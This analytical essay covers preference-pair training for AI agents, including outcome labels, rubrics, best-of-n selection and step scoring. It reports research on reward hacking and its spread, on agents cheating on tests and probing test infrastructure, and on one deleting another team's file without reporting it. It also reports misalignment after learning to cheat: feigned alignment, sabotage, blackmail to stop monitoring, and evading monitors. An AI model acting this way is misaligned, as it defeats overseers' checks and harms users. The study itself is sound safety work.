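| Frequency of harm | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
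|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

In these runs, the agent takes the dangerous action. If only one run in ten reaches a situation where that action is possible, developers need ten times as many runs.

Suppose a developer collects 4,000 runs, eight for each of 500 tasks. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data, there is a 67% chance that none of them does. If customers then use the agent a million times, it should destroy data about 100 times.

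The same arithmetic applies to a judge's errors. Mohammadi notes that finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

A single harmful failure is also not enough for a model to learn to avoid the harm, because it gives only a handful of pairs. And a binary label gives a deleted customer database the same weight as a wrongly formatted date. Suppose a cautious method fails harmlessly in 1% of runs, while a quicker method fails only by deleting the database, in 0.1% of runs. By the odds formula from the section on same-point pairs, outcome labels favour the quick method by about 10 to 1. But if deleting the database is as bad as 1,000 ordinary failures, the quick method's expected loss per run is 100 times as high.

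Collecting more runs makes this preference for the quick method more certain. To reverse it, developers have to give severe harms more weight or create situations where they occur.

### Asking and declining

Sometimes the best action is to admit that a task can't be done. If the outcome check counts every unfinished task as a failure, that admission will never be the chosen response, but a guess that works 5% of the time sometimes will be.

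Asking a question is different because it can lead to success if somebody answers. This may be why *Davinci-Tool* improved so much on tasks with a missing parameter, which the user can supply, while its score on tasks with a missing function fell slightly. Without a simulated user, asking may end the run, and the run is then labelled the same way as if the agent had given up.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether agents decline when they should. They wrote requests, such as looking up a building's current occupancy, that could be answered only with a particular tool, then withheld it. In one condition the agent had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. An honest agent would say it couldn't answer. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one, along with its average reward on ordinary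 tool-use tasks.

| Version | No tools | Irrelevant tool only | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

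Reinforcement learning with reasoning doubled the task reward but left the model almost unable to decline. Its ability to follow ordinary instructions barely changed, so the training did not make it worse at everything.

Outcome rewards are only part of the explanation. The version trained with the same data and reward function but without written reasoning became only slightly worse at declining. Training with reasoning on school mathematics, which involves no tools, also increased invented tool use. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is most closely associated with the problem. The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its rate of invented tool use from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tools were available and from 36.2% to 56.8% when only an irrelevant tool was available.

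To repair the model, Yin and colleagues trained it with DPO on two kinds of pair. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected response invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it correctly and the rejected response refused. They included the second kind to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

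DPO reversed about 60% of the increase in invented tool use when no tools were available, but it also removed about half of the gain in task reward. The resulting model was still better than the original at ordinary tasks and still more likely to invent tool use. One DPO run on one model is not enough to show that this trade-off is unavoidable, as Yin and colleagues claim. A different mix of the two kinds of pair might have preserved more of the task reward. But the experiment shows that preference pairs can teach an agent to decline if declining is the chosen response in some of them. Ordinary task outcomes provide such pairs only if the task set includes impossible tasks and the check rewards the agent for recognising them.

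### Using tools that aren't needed

Good judgement also includes not using a tool when the agent already knows the answer. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how reliably they could solve it. They then gave the models a Python interpreter and counted the calls. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without tools.

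Zeng and colleagues identify two causes. One is that models misjudge what they know, so they reach for a tool when they don't need it. The other is training that rewards only the final answer. They describe the best choice with a simple rule: use the tool if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{tool}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{no tool}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $C$ is the cost of each option and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. Outcome labels set $\lambda$ to zero. A tool that improves the chance of success by one in ten thousand is then worth using, however slow or expensive it is.

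This explains wasteful calls better than harmful ones. If calling a tool makes the answer less likely to be right, the left side is negative and the call fails the rule even when cost has no weight. Harmful calls must therefore come from misjudgement, or from training that hasn't yet corrected them.

The training experiments support the explanation that models make extra tool calls when nothing penalises them. During training on outcome rewards alone, Qwen2.5-7B's average number of tool-call turns on hard problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Further training with a penalty of 0.05 per call for correct answers reduced the number of turns across three tests from 5.1 to 1.7. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average, but by four on one of the harder tests.

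DPO can also reduce tool overuse if the pairs reflect how many calls each run made. Zeng and colleagues paired correct runs that made few or no tool calls with runs that made many. This cut calls by 82.8% on ReTool-32B, a model trained to use tools through online reinforcement learning, but by only 22.7% on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by 3% on ReTool-32B and 1% on Qwen3-8B.

### The case for judging by results

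Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to prefer outcome labels. Users mostly care whether the agent did what they asked, and people usually dispute success less than other measures. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the whole run in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, yet even they call task success "indispensable, but insufficient".

Process scores depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Wu and colleagues give efficiency twice the weight of verification. A company whose agents handle medical records might want the opposite, which could change the ranking of runs. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, and they used the same comparison to set the cut-off for a lucky pass. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a successful run that resembles a failed one, which is a reasonable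 warning sign but not an independent standard of good work.

Scoring rules can also have large effects. Fan and colleagues used step scores to help choose the best of eight runs on GAIA. With one judge, dropping the rule that an earlier mistake carries over to later steps lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9%. With another judge, dropping the rule raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8%.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked whether a process score adds anything once developers know the outcome and the cost. They had three small Qwen3 models write tests for known software bugs without seeing the fixes. The visible outcome was whether each test ran and failed on the faulty code, as a good test should. The hidden consequence was whether the test passed once the real fix was in place and still failed after an unrelated change. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced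 a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those tests also met the hidden standard.

Five judges rated how well the agent had worked in each run. Yan and colleagues measured predictions with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good run ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The visible outcome and cost alone gave an AUC of 0.826. The four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added at most 0.023, which was not distinguishable from zero. The 32-billion-parameter judge added 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.095.

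Most of that gain did not require a judge. When the researchers added eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run tests, the large judge's contribution fell to 0.020 and was no longer clearly above zero. A developer with a small judge may therefore get better results from counting actions than from using the judge to produce a process score.

Process information was more useful where the visible outcome was less informative. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code as intended, those with above-median process scores met the hidden standard 42.0% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the rest. All 722 runs have the same outcome label, as do the runs when developers build preference pairs from successes.

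The study also found something close to outcome bias in a language model. When the researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter judge the result of the visible check, its process scores predicted the hidden consequence much better, with an AUC of 0.831 instead of 0.728. Showing it the correct fix made no clear difference. But the judge was supposed to rate the work, and once it had the check's result, its scores partly repeated information the developers already had. Developers should therefore withhold the outcome until the judge has scored the run, or they may count the same evidence twice.

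These results are a strong argument against using small judges by default, but they don't settle whether judging process is useful. The judges in the main comparison all came from one model family, and the largest was far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The test also measured prediction, whereas Wu and colleagues found that process scores helped in training. Finally, Yan and colleagues evaluated a process score by how well it predicted a later result, so looking for a backup would count as good only if somebody in the sample needed the files.

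## Success that satisfies only the check, and what can be added to the label

In reward hacking, an agent passes the outcome check without doing the task, unlike in a lucky pass, where it works badly but usually still does the task. For example, a coding agent can make the tests pass without fixing the bug, and a research agent can find the stored answer instead of working it out. These runs are still labelled successes, so they go on the chosen side of preference pairs and DPO makes them more probable. If the developer then collects new runs from the trained model, more of them will be hacks.

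### How a small share grows

Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are hacks, 28% are genuine successes and 70% are failures. Every hack passes the check, so the agent's apparent success rate is 30%, and one passing run in fifteen is a hack. After each round of DPO, the developer collects new runs and uses the trained model as the new reference.

Suppose also that each round multiplies the odds of an honest success against a failure by $m_g$, and the odds of a hack against a failure by $m_h$. The formula for the optimal model in the first section has this form if every run of the same kind earns the same reward. After $k$ rounds, the share of hacks is

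$$\frac{2\,m_h^k}{2\,m_h^k + 28\,m_g^k + 70}.$$

If both multipliers are 2, hacks rise from 2% of runs to 6.2% after five rounds and can never exceed 6.7%. Hacks gain no advantage over honest successes from the label, so there are always fourteen honest successes for each hack.

Hacks may spread faster than that, because the same trick often works on many checks. Pairs from different tasks then all reinforce the same behaviour, while genuine solutions have less in common. The table shows the case where $m_h$ is 4 and $m_g$ is still 2.

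| Round | Hacks | Honest successes | Failures | Success rate according to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 28% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 6% | 42% | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 93% |
| 5 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 98% |

The measured success rate rises in every round, so a developer who looked only at the last column would see no reason to stop. But the real rate peaks in the third round and then falls almost to where it started. The multipliers are invented, and assuming five productive rounds is optimistic, since ETO stopped improving after one to three rounds.

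The problem is even worse on tasks that the agent can't do, because there are no honest successes and every chosen run is a hack. Even with a multiplier of 2, hacks on those tasks would rise from 2% of runs to 40% in five rounds.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) suggests that this is a realistic worry. It looked for hard coding tasks by measuring how much the reward varied between repeated runs, and found that leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them. Preference pairs also come from tasks where the reward varies.

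### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates it reported in November 2026 included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The 2% in the worked example is near the low end of this range.

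*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under that prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. The cheating methods also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

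Earlier audits of the benchmark Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs in one study and 3.4% of successful runs in another. The gap between those figures and 37.1% is a good reason not to pool rates from different tests, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises. The rates depend on the task, the agent's tools, whether it can inspect the tests and how the auditors define cheating. Comparisons within one test are more informative. On one benchmark that *EvalSafetyGap* cites, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

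A low rate in known scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes it as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but it matters to anyone who plans to label runs with a language model. Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace a check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

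Hacks can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty shared record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Developers who collect runs for preference pairs should therefore keep the runs separate, because a shared memory could spread one hack to dozens of them before training starts.

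### Wider effects of learning to cheat

Training that rewards cheating may also change how a model behaves outside the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025, and several groups have since tried to reproduce it. In the original study, a model learned about some exploits from synthetic documents or hints in its prompt, then went through reinforcement learning in Anthropic's coding environments. After it learned to cheat, it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable, so that the model doesn't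 learn to associate cheating with disobedience.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The experiment used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct solution would fail, and gave the model hints about the exploits. Within 24 training steps, about one pass through the problems, the runs that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. The same models became more willing to frame a colleague for misconduct and to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. With inoculation prompts, models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

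Jose and Stastny then tried to convey the same message earlier, by training a model on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers agreed with the documents, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat the model became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them. A model's stated attitude to cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

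Other replications found less misalignment beyond the cheating itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with prompts that described the exploits and told the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat, but wider misalignment varied between models and runs, and much of it came from the test with the framed colleague. Penalising movement away from the reference model, as $\beta$ does in DPO, did not prevent cheating at most of the strengths they tried. A stronger penalty also made models more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which would make hacks harder to find by reading transcripts.

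Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding environments, without telling them about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat often, but they showed almost no wider misalignment on the tests from Anthropic's study.

A second Anthropic study may help explain the disagreement. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But where there was no obvious grader, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation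 or research sabotage. Ordinary alignment tests could therefore miss the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov's null result comes largely from tests without a clear reward, though their models also exploited unfamiliar environments less persistently.

All of these studies used online reinforcement learning, and none tested DPO. DPO has one advantage here because it learns from a fixed set of runs. Developers can search those runs for hacks before training starts, and a hack that appears in none of them can't be in a chosen run. Developers lose much of this advantage if they keep collecting new runs.

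Offline training isn't safe in itself, though. Yudelson and Ivanov report that both of their models became broadly misaligned after SFT on examples of misbehaviour. They also cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which models trained by SFT on toy conversations about reward hacking later cheated at unfamiliar tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. DPO with an added SFT term imitates the chosen run directly, so it probably carries some of the same risk. Inoculation prompting was first developed for SFT, so it is worth trying with DPO, but it requires different prompts in training and in use, which may have hurt performance in Tang's project.

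### Rules and side effects as conditions of success

The most direct fix is to require more for a run to count as a success. A customer-service run could fail if the agent skips a required confirmation, and a coding run could fail if the agent edits the tests. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The run would pass a check on free space unless the check also looked for deleted files that were in use.

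User complaints suggest that such conditions matter at least as much as preventing cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model classified 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, but only 6% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and a user is more likely to notice a deleted folder than a faked test result, so the true proportions may differ.

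Adding a condition to the label moves the bad runs it catches from the chosen side to the rejected side, where DPO makes them less probable. How well this works depends on the kind of hack the checker misses. Suppose a checker catches 80% of hacks and wrongly rejects 5% of honest successes. If it misses hacks at random, 20% of them pass, compared with 95% of honest successes. By the odds formula for same-point pairs, the odds are then 76 to 1 that a pair has honest work as chosen and a hack as rejected, rather than the reverse.

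If the missed hacks are of a type that the checker can't see, training continues to reward them. In the earlier table, removing four fifths of the hacks would only delay their growth relative to honest successes by a little over two rounds. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six toy environments, each with a monitor that could detect only some versions of a hack. Penalising the detected versions did not suppress the undetected ones. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this failure, so the result shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

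Adding conditions to the label mainly takes engineering work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited their environments beforehand but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some widely used public environments leaked the answers, and others had tasks that were missing essential parts. Every condition also rejects some good runs. If ten conditions each independently reject 2% of good runs, together they reject about 18%.

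Developers can also plant a known loophole and record whether the agent uses it. This lets them measure how often the agent cheats, without having to interpret its transcripts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for 89 command-line tasks. Developers could use a run that exploits the planted loophole directly as the rejected example in a pair. But a model trained this way might learn to avoid only that loophole, so they would need to test it on others.

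### Rubrics and process labels

Once a run has met the conditions, a rubric can rank it against other successful runs. This also produces more pairs from tasks that the agent nearly always solves, which would otherwise yield few. A rubric for the flight-booking agent might give credit for reading the fare rules before offering a change, listing the costs and waiting for consent. If one successful run did all three and another only waited for consent, the first would become the chosen response.

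Some evidence suggests that ranking successful runs helps. In Wu and colleagues' SFT experiment, successful runs with high process scores made better training data than randomly chosen ones. But Yan and colleagues found that process scores from small judge models added almost nothing to what the outcome and cost already predicted. A rubric is therefore most useful where the judge is strong or the rubric's items are easy to verify, such as whether a confirmation message came before a refund.

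The judge also uses compute. Small differences between its scores are mostly noise, so developers should pair only successes whose scores clearly differ.

Combining outcome and process in one number needs care. Suppose a run's total score is its outcome (1 or 0) plus $w$ times its process score. A hack that passes with a process score of 0.1 then beats an honest failure with a process score of 0.9 unless

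$$0.9\,w > 1 + 0.1\,w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 1.25.$$

With a weight that high, a clumsy but honest success with the same process score of 0.1 would also rank below the failure. No weight can separate the clumsy success from the hack, because their scores are identical. It is better to count a run that cheats as a failure and use the rubric only to rank the runs that pass.

A rubric can also be reward-hacked. If the judge relies on the agent's own account, training will favour agents that describe careful work, whether or not they did it. The judge should therefore compare each claim with the tool results. Prior character training is unlikely to remove the need for this check. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character training did not stop gpt-oss-20b from learning to exploit coding environments when reinforcement learning rewarded doing so.

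### Pairs that reward asking or declining

*The Reasoning Trap* showed that DPO can make an agent more willing to admit that it lacks a necessary tool, though this somewhat reduces its ordinary performance. Impossible tasks make it easy to build preference pairs that discourage cheating. The test set used in *It's Just a Small Weapon* includes coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating or by writing code that caters to the wrong tests. The usual label can then be reversed, so that a run that passes becomes the rejected response and one that reports the contradiction becomes the chosen response.

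A rule or a judge has to check an agent's report that a task can't be done, because an agent that gives up on everything would also fail the tests. The dataset also needs solvable versions of the same tasks, with the completed task as the chosen response. Pairs that teach the agent to ask questions need to include some tasks where no information is missing. Otherwise, the agent may learn to decline or ask every time.

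Similar pairs could train agents to be honest about partial work. If two runs fail, and one agent reports that two tests still fail while the other claims success, the first run is better for the user. Under outcome labels alone, the runs tie and the pair is discarded, but comparing each final message with the test log is enough to rank them.

### Reviewing a sample by hand

Reading a sample of runs can catch hacks that nobody wrote a rule for. If 2% of all runs are hacks, a reviewer has to read 149 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the worked example, 6.7% of accepted runs are hacks, so 44 accepted runs would be enough, which takes a little over seven hours per round at ten minutes each. The sample should be random, since a reviewer who reads only flagged runs will never see the hacks that the automatic checks miss.

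In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the researchers inspected by hand a sample of 400 submissions that their rule had labelled as hacks, and confirmed all 400. The share of the rule's hack labels that are wrong is therefore probably below about 0.75%. But the sample included no submissions that the rule had cleared, so it can't be used to estimate how many hacks the rule missed.

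Finding one hack is usually useful beyond the run where it was found, because the developer can write a rule that detects it, apply the rule to the whole dataset and move every matching run to the rejected side before training.

### People and outcome checks

A person can recognise cheating that nobody anticipated, whereas a program catches only what its author thought to test for. People can also object to reckless actions that happened to cause no harm, such as deleting a folder without checking for a backup.

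People are much less reliable on details and long records, as the examples of the shop customer's lamp and the overlooked cheaper car showed. Outcome bias affects them too, so human reviewers, like model judges, should not see the outcome label before judging an agent's conduct.

Labelling runs by hand takes much more of people's time than checking results with a program. OffSeeker trained on about 21,000 whole-trajectory pairs. If a person needed 20 minutes to compare two runs, labelling them all would take about 7,000 hours, and a second opinion would double that. Reviewers would also make more mistakes as they got tired. It makes more sense to use programs to check results and have people judge conduct, review samples of accepted runs and write better checks.

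Some work has no outcome to check when the label is needed. The value of a research proposal, for example, may not be clear for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

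Researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussion, little better than guessing. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of comparisons, counting only preferences they reported holding with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, for which estimated agreement is 77%. That estimate uses each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

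The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and this was the best score of several models, so it is weak evidence that any of them shared the researchers' judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Models' general ability has improved quickly, but their scores on this test have not obviously risen, though 92 pairs are too few to detect a small improvement.

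The labels record which proposals a group of researchers preferred, but nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A reader of the Anthropic Fellows Program's *TASTE* announcement also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Developers who need human labels can benefit from letting reviewers discuss their disagreements and dropping the comparisons the reviewers aren't sure about, though the remaining pairs will cover only the clearer cases.

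### Learning research judgement from later results

Another approach is to wait for an outcome. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) builds pairs of research ideas, each represented by a paper's title and abstract, and marks the one with more citations as preferred. A model called Scientific Judge learns to predict these labels, then serves as the reward model for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. This is the RLHF procedure from the first section, with citations in place of a rater's choice.

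*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict which approaches will prove useful before anyone has carried them out. Its label is how fast a paper gathers citations, measured as the slope of a line fitted to its citation counts over time. Labels like this are plentiful and need no expert raters, but they arrive late and depend a lot on luck. They also reward whatever attracts citations, such as a fashionable topic or a widely used dataset, so a model trained on them could learn to propose popular ideas instead of sound ones.

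*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature as it stood in 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers published in 2026 instead of using citations to judge them. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This measure would penalise a good idea that nobody happened to pursue, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing where they came from. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. The models' proposals fell furthest behind the real papers in expected success and least in presentation, so a label based on how convincing a proposal sounds would miss much of the difference.

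## Preferences applied in training and preferences applied in use

Developers can use evidence from good and bad runs to change an agent's behaviour either in training or in use. Suppose past runs show that the flight-booking agent does better when it reads the fare rules before offering a change. A developer can turn those runs into preference pairs and train on them with DPO. This training-time signal changes the weights once, and afterwards the agent tends to read the rules first without needing the pairs again. An inference-time signal acts during each run without changing the weights. For example, a scorer might choose among several possible next actions, or the agent's prompt might include a note about fare rules.

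### Choosing the best of several runs

Best-of-n selection is the simplest inference-time method. The agent attempts a task $n$ times, a check or a learned scorer rates the finished runs, and the system submits one of them. If each run independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. A perfect selector, which always picks a successful run if there is one, would therefore succeed 94% of the time.

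Most checks make mistakes. The check in the earlier section on labelling accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. A single run therefore has a 27% chance of being a success that the check accepts, and a 34% chance of passing at all. If the system submits a random accepted run, and fails the task when the check accepts none, its success rate is

$$S_n = \frac{0.27}{0.34}\,\big(1 - 0.66^n\big).$$

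The fraction is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and the bracket is the chance that the check accepts at least one run. Iyengar (2026) proves the general version in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Eight attempts give a success rate of 77%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 79%.

| Attempts | Perfect check | Check accepts 1% of failures | Check accepts 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
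| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 71% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 90% | 77% |
| No limit | 100% | 97% | 79% |

When an agent has only one attempt, an imperfect check lowers the success rate because it can only discard the run. Iyengar found the same with a real coding agent. When the agent had one attempt, discarding patches that a language-model judge rated below 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

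The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem on the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, which would give a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call brought almost no improvement. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change brought an improvement of as much as 4.8 points.

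Wrong answers that pass the tests can also do harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that the tests accepted. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even with free computing. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

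A check's error rates also depend on the model. Iyengar reports that the standard tests for a set of short programming tasks accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. (GPT-4o's passing programs are nonetheless more likely to be correct, because it writes far fewer wrong ones.) Developers should therefore measure a check's error rates again after DPO has changed the agent.

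Selection can move behaviour only a limited distance from the original model. The KL divergence between the selected runs and the model's ordinary runs is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets out. The bound is 1.2 for eight attempts and 3.2 for 64. In the example with a perfect check and eight attempts, the actual divergence is 0.93.

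In that example, selection and training have the same target. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, the optimal model from the first section multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta \approx 0.27$, this raises the success rate from 30% to 94% and, ignoring luck in the environment, gives exactly the same behaviour as best-of-8. A model that reached this optimum would need only one attempt per task, but real training only partly closes the gap.

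### Over-optimising a scorer

The 79% ceiling applies to a yes/no check, but a scorer that ranks runs can do worse as $n$ grows. The agent from the section on reward hacking produces 2% hacks, 28% honest successes and 70% failures. If a learned scorer rates hacks slightly above honest successes, best-of-n submits a hack whenever the candidates include one, so the chance of submitting an honest success is $0.98^n - 0.70^n$.

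| Attempts | Honest success | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 4 | 68% | 8% |
| 8 | 79% | 15% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |

The submitted run's average score rises with the number of attempts throughout the table, but real performance peaks at eight or nine attempts and by the last row is below that of a single run. With a yes/no check that accepted both hacks and honest successes, the submitted run would be a hack at most 6.7% of the time.

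*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this rise and fall in experiments with language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as one of four possible shapes: real quality may keep improving, improve and then fall, fall and then improve, or fall from the start. The shape depends on where the scorer's errors lie. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that distance from the original model can't determine the shape on its own, because a small shift is enough to exploit an error that the model's ordinary runs already encounter.

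The remedies make selection less greedy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version that avoids responses the original model would rarely give, on the grounds that the scorer is least reliable on them. Another remedy picks among the candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a greater chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. When the simulator used for scoring incorrectly predicted how the robot would respond, random selection weighted by score raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%.

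### Scoring steps while the agent works

Best-of-n selects among runs only after they finish. A step scorer, or process reward model, rates each action as the agent proposes it, so the system can abandon a bad path early. For agents, the scorer usually estimates the action's value, which is the chance that the run will succeed if the agent takes that action and then continues as it normally would.

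In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained such a scorer from outcome labels alone. They collected 16 runs per task and worked backwards from each result, using the scorer's predictions for later steps to set the targets for earlier ones. Their loss also covers the change in value from one step to the next, which measures progress. Running 16 continuations from every step instead used almost twice as many tokens on WebShop and produced a worse scorer.

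The scorer then guided a beam search, which keeps several unfinished runs, samples several next actions for each, scores all the results and keeps the best. The table gives success rates on WebShop and TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. "8×8" means eight unfinished runs with eight next actions each.

| Method | WebShop, 0.5B | WebShop, 3B | TextCraft, 0.5B | TextCraft, 3B |
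|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.5 | 46.0 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| SFT on the agent's own successes | 39.0 | 48.0 | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Outcome scorer, 2×2 | 19.5 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Outcome scorer, 8×8 | 8.0 | 57.0 | 27.8 | 43.3 |
| Step scorer, 2×2 | 30.5 | 61.0 | 28.8 | 47.4 |
| Step scorer, 8×8 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 32.9 | 56.7 |

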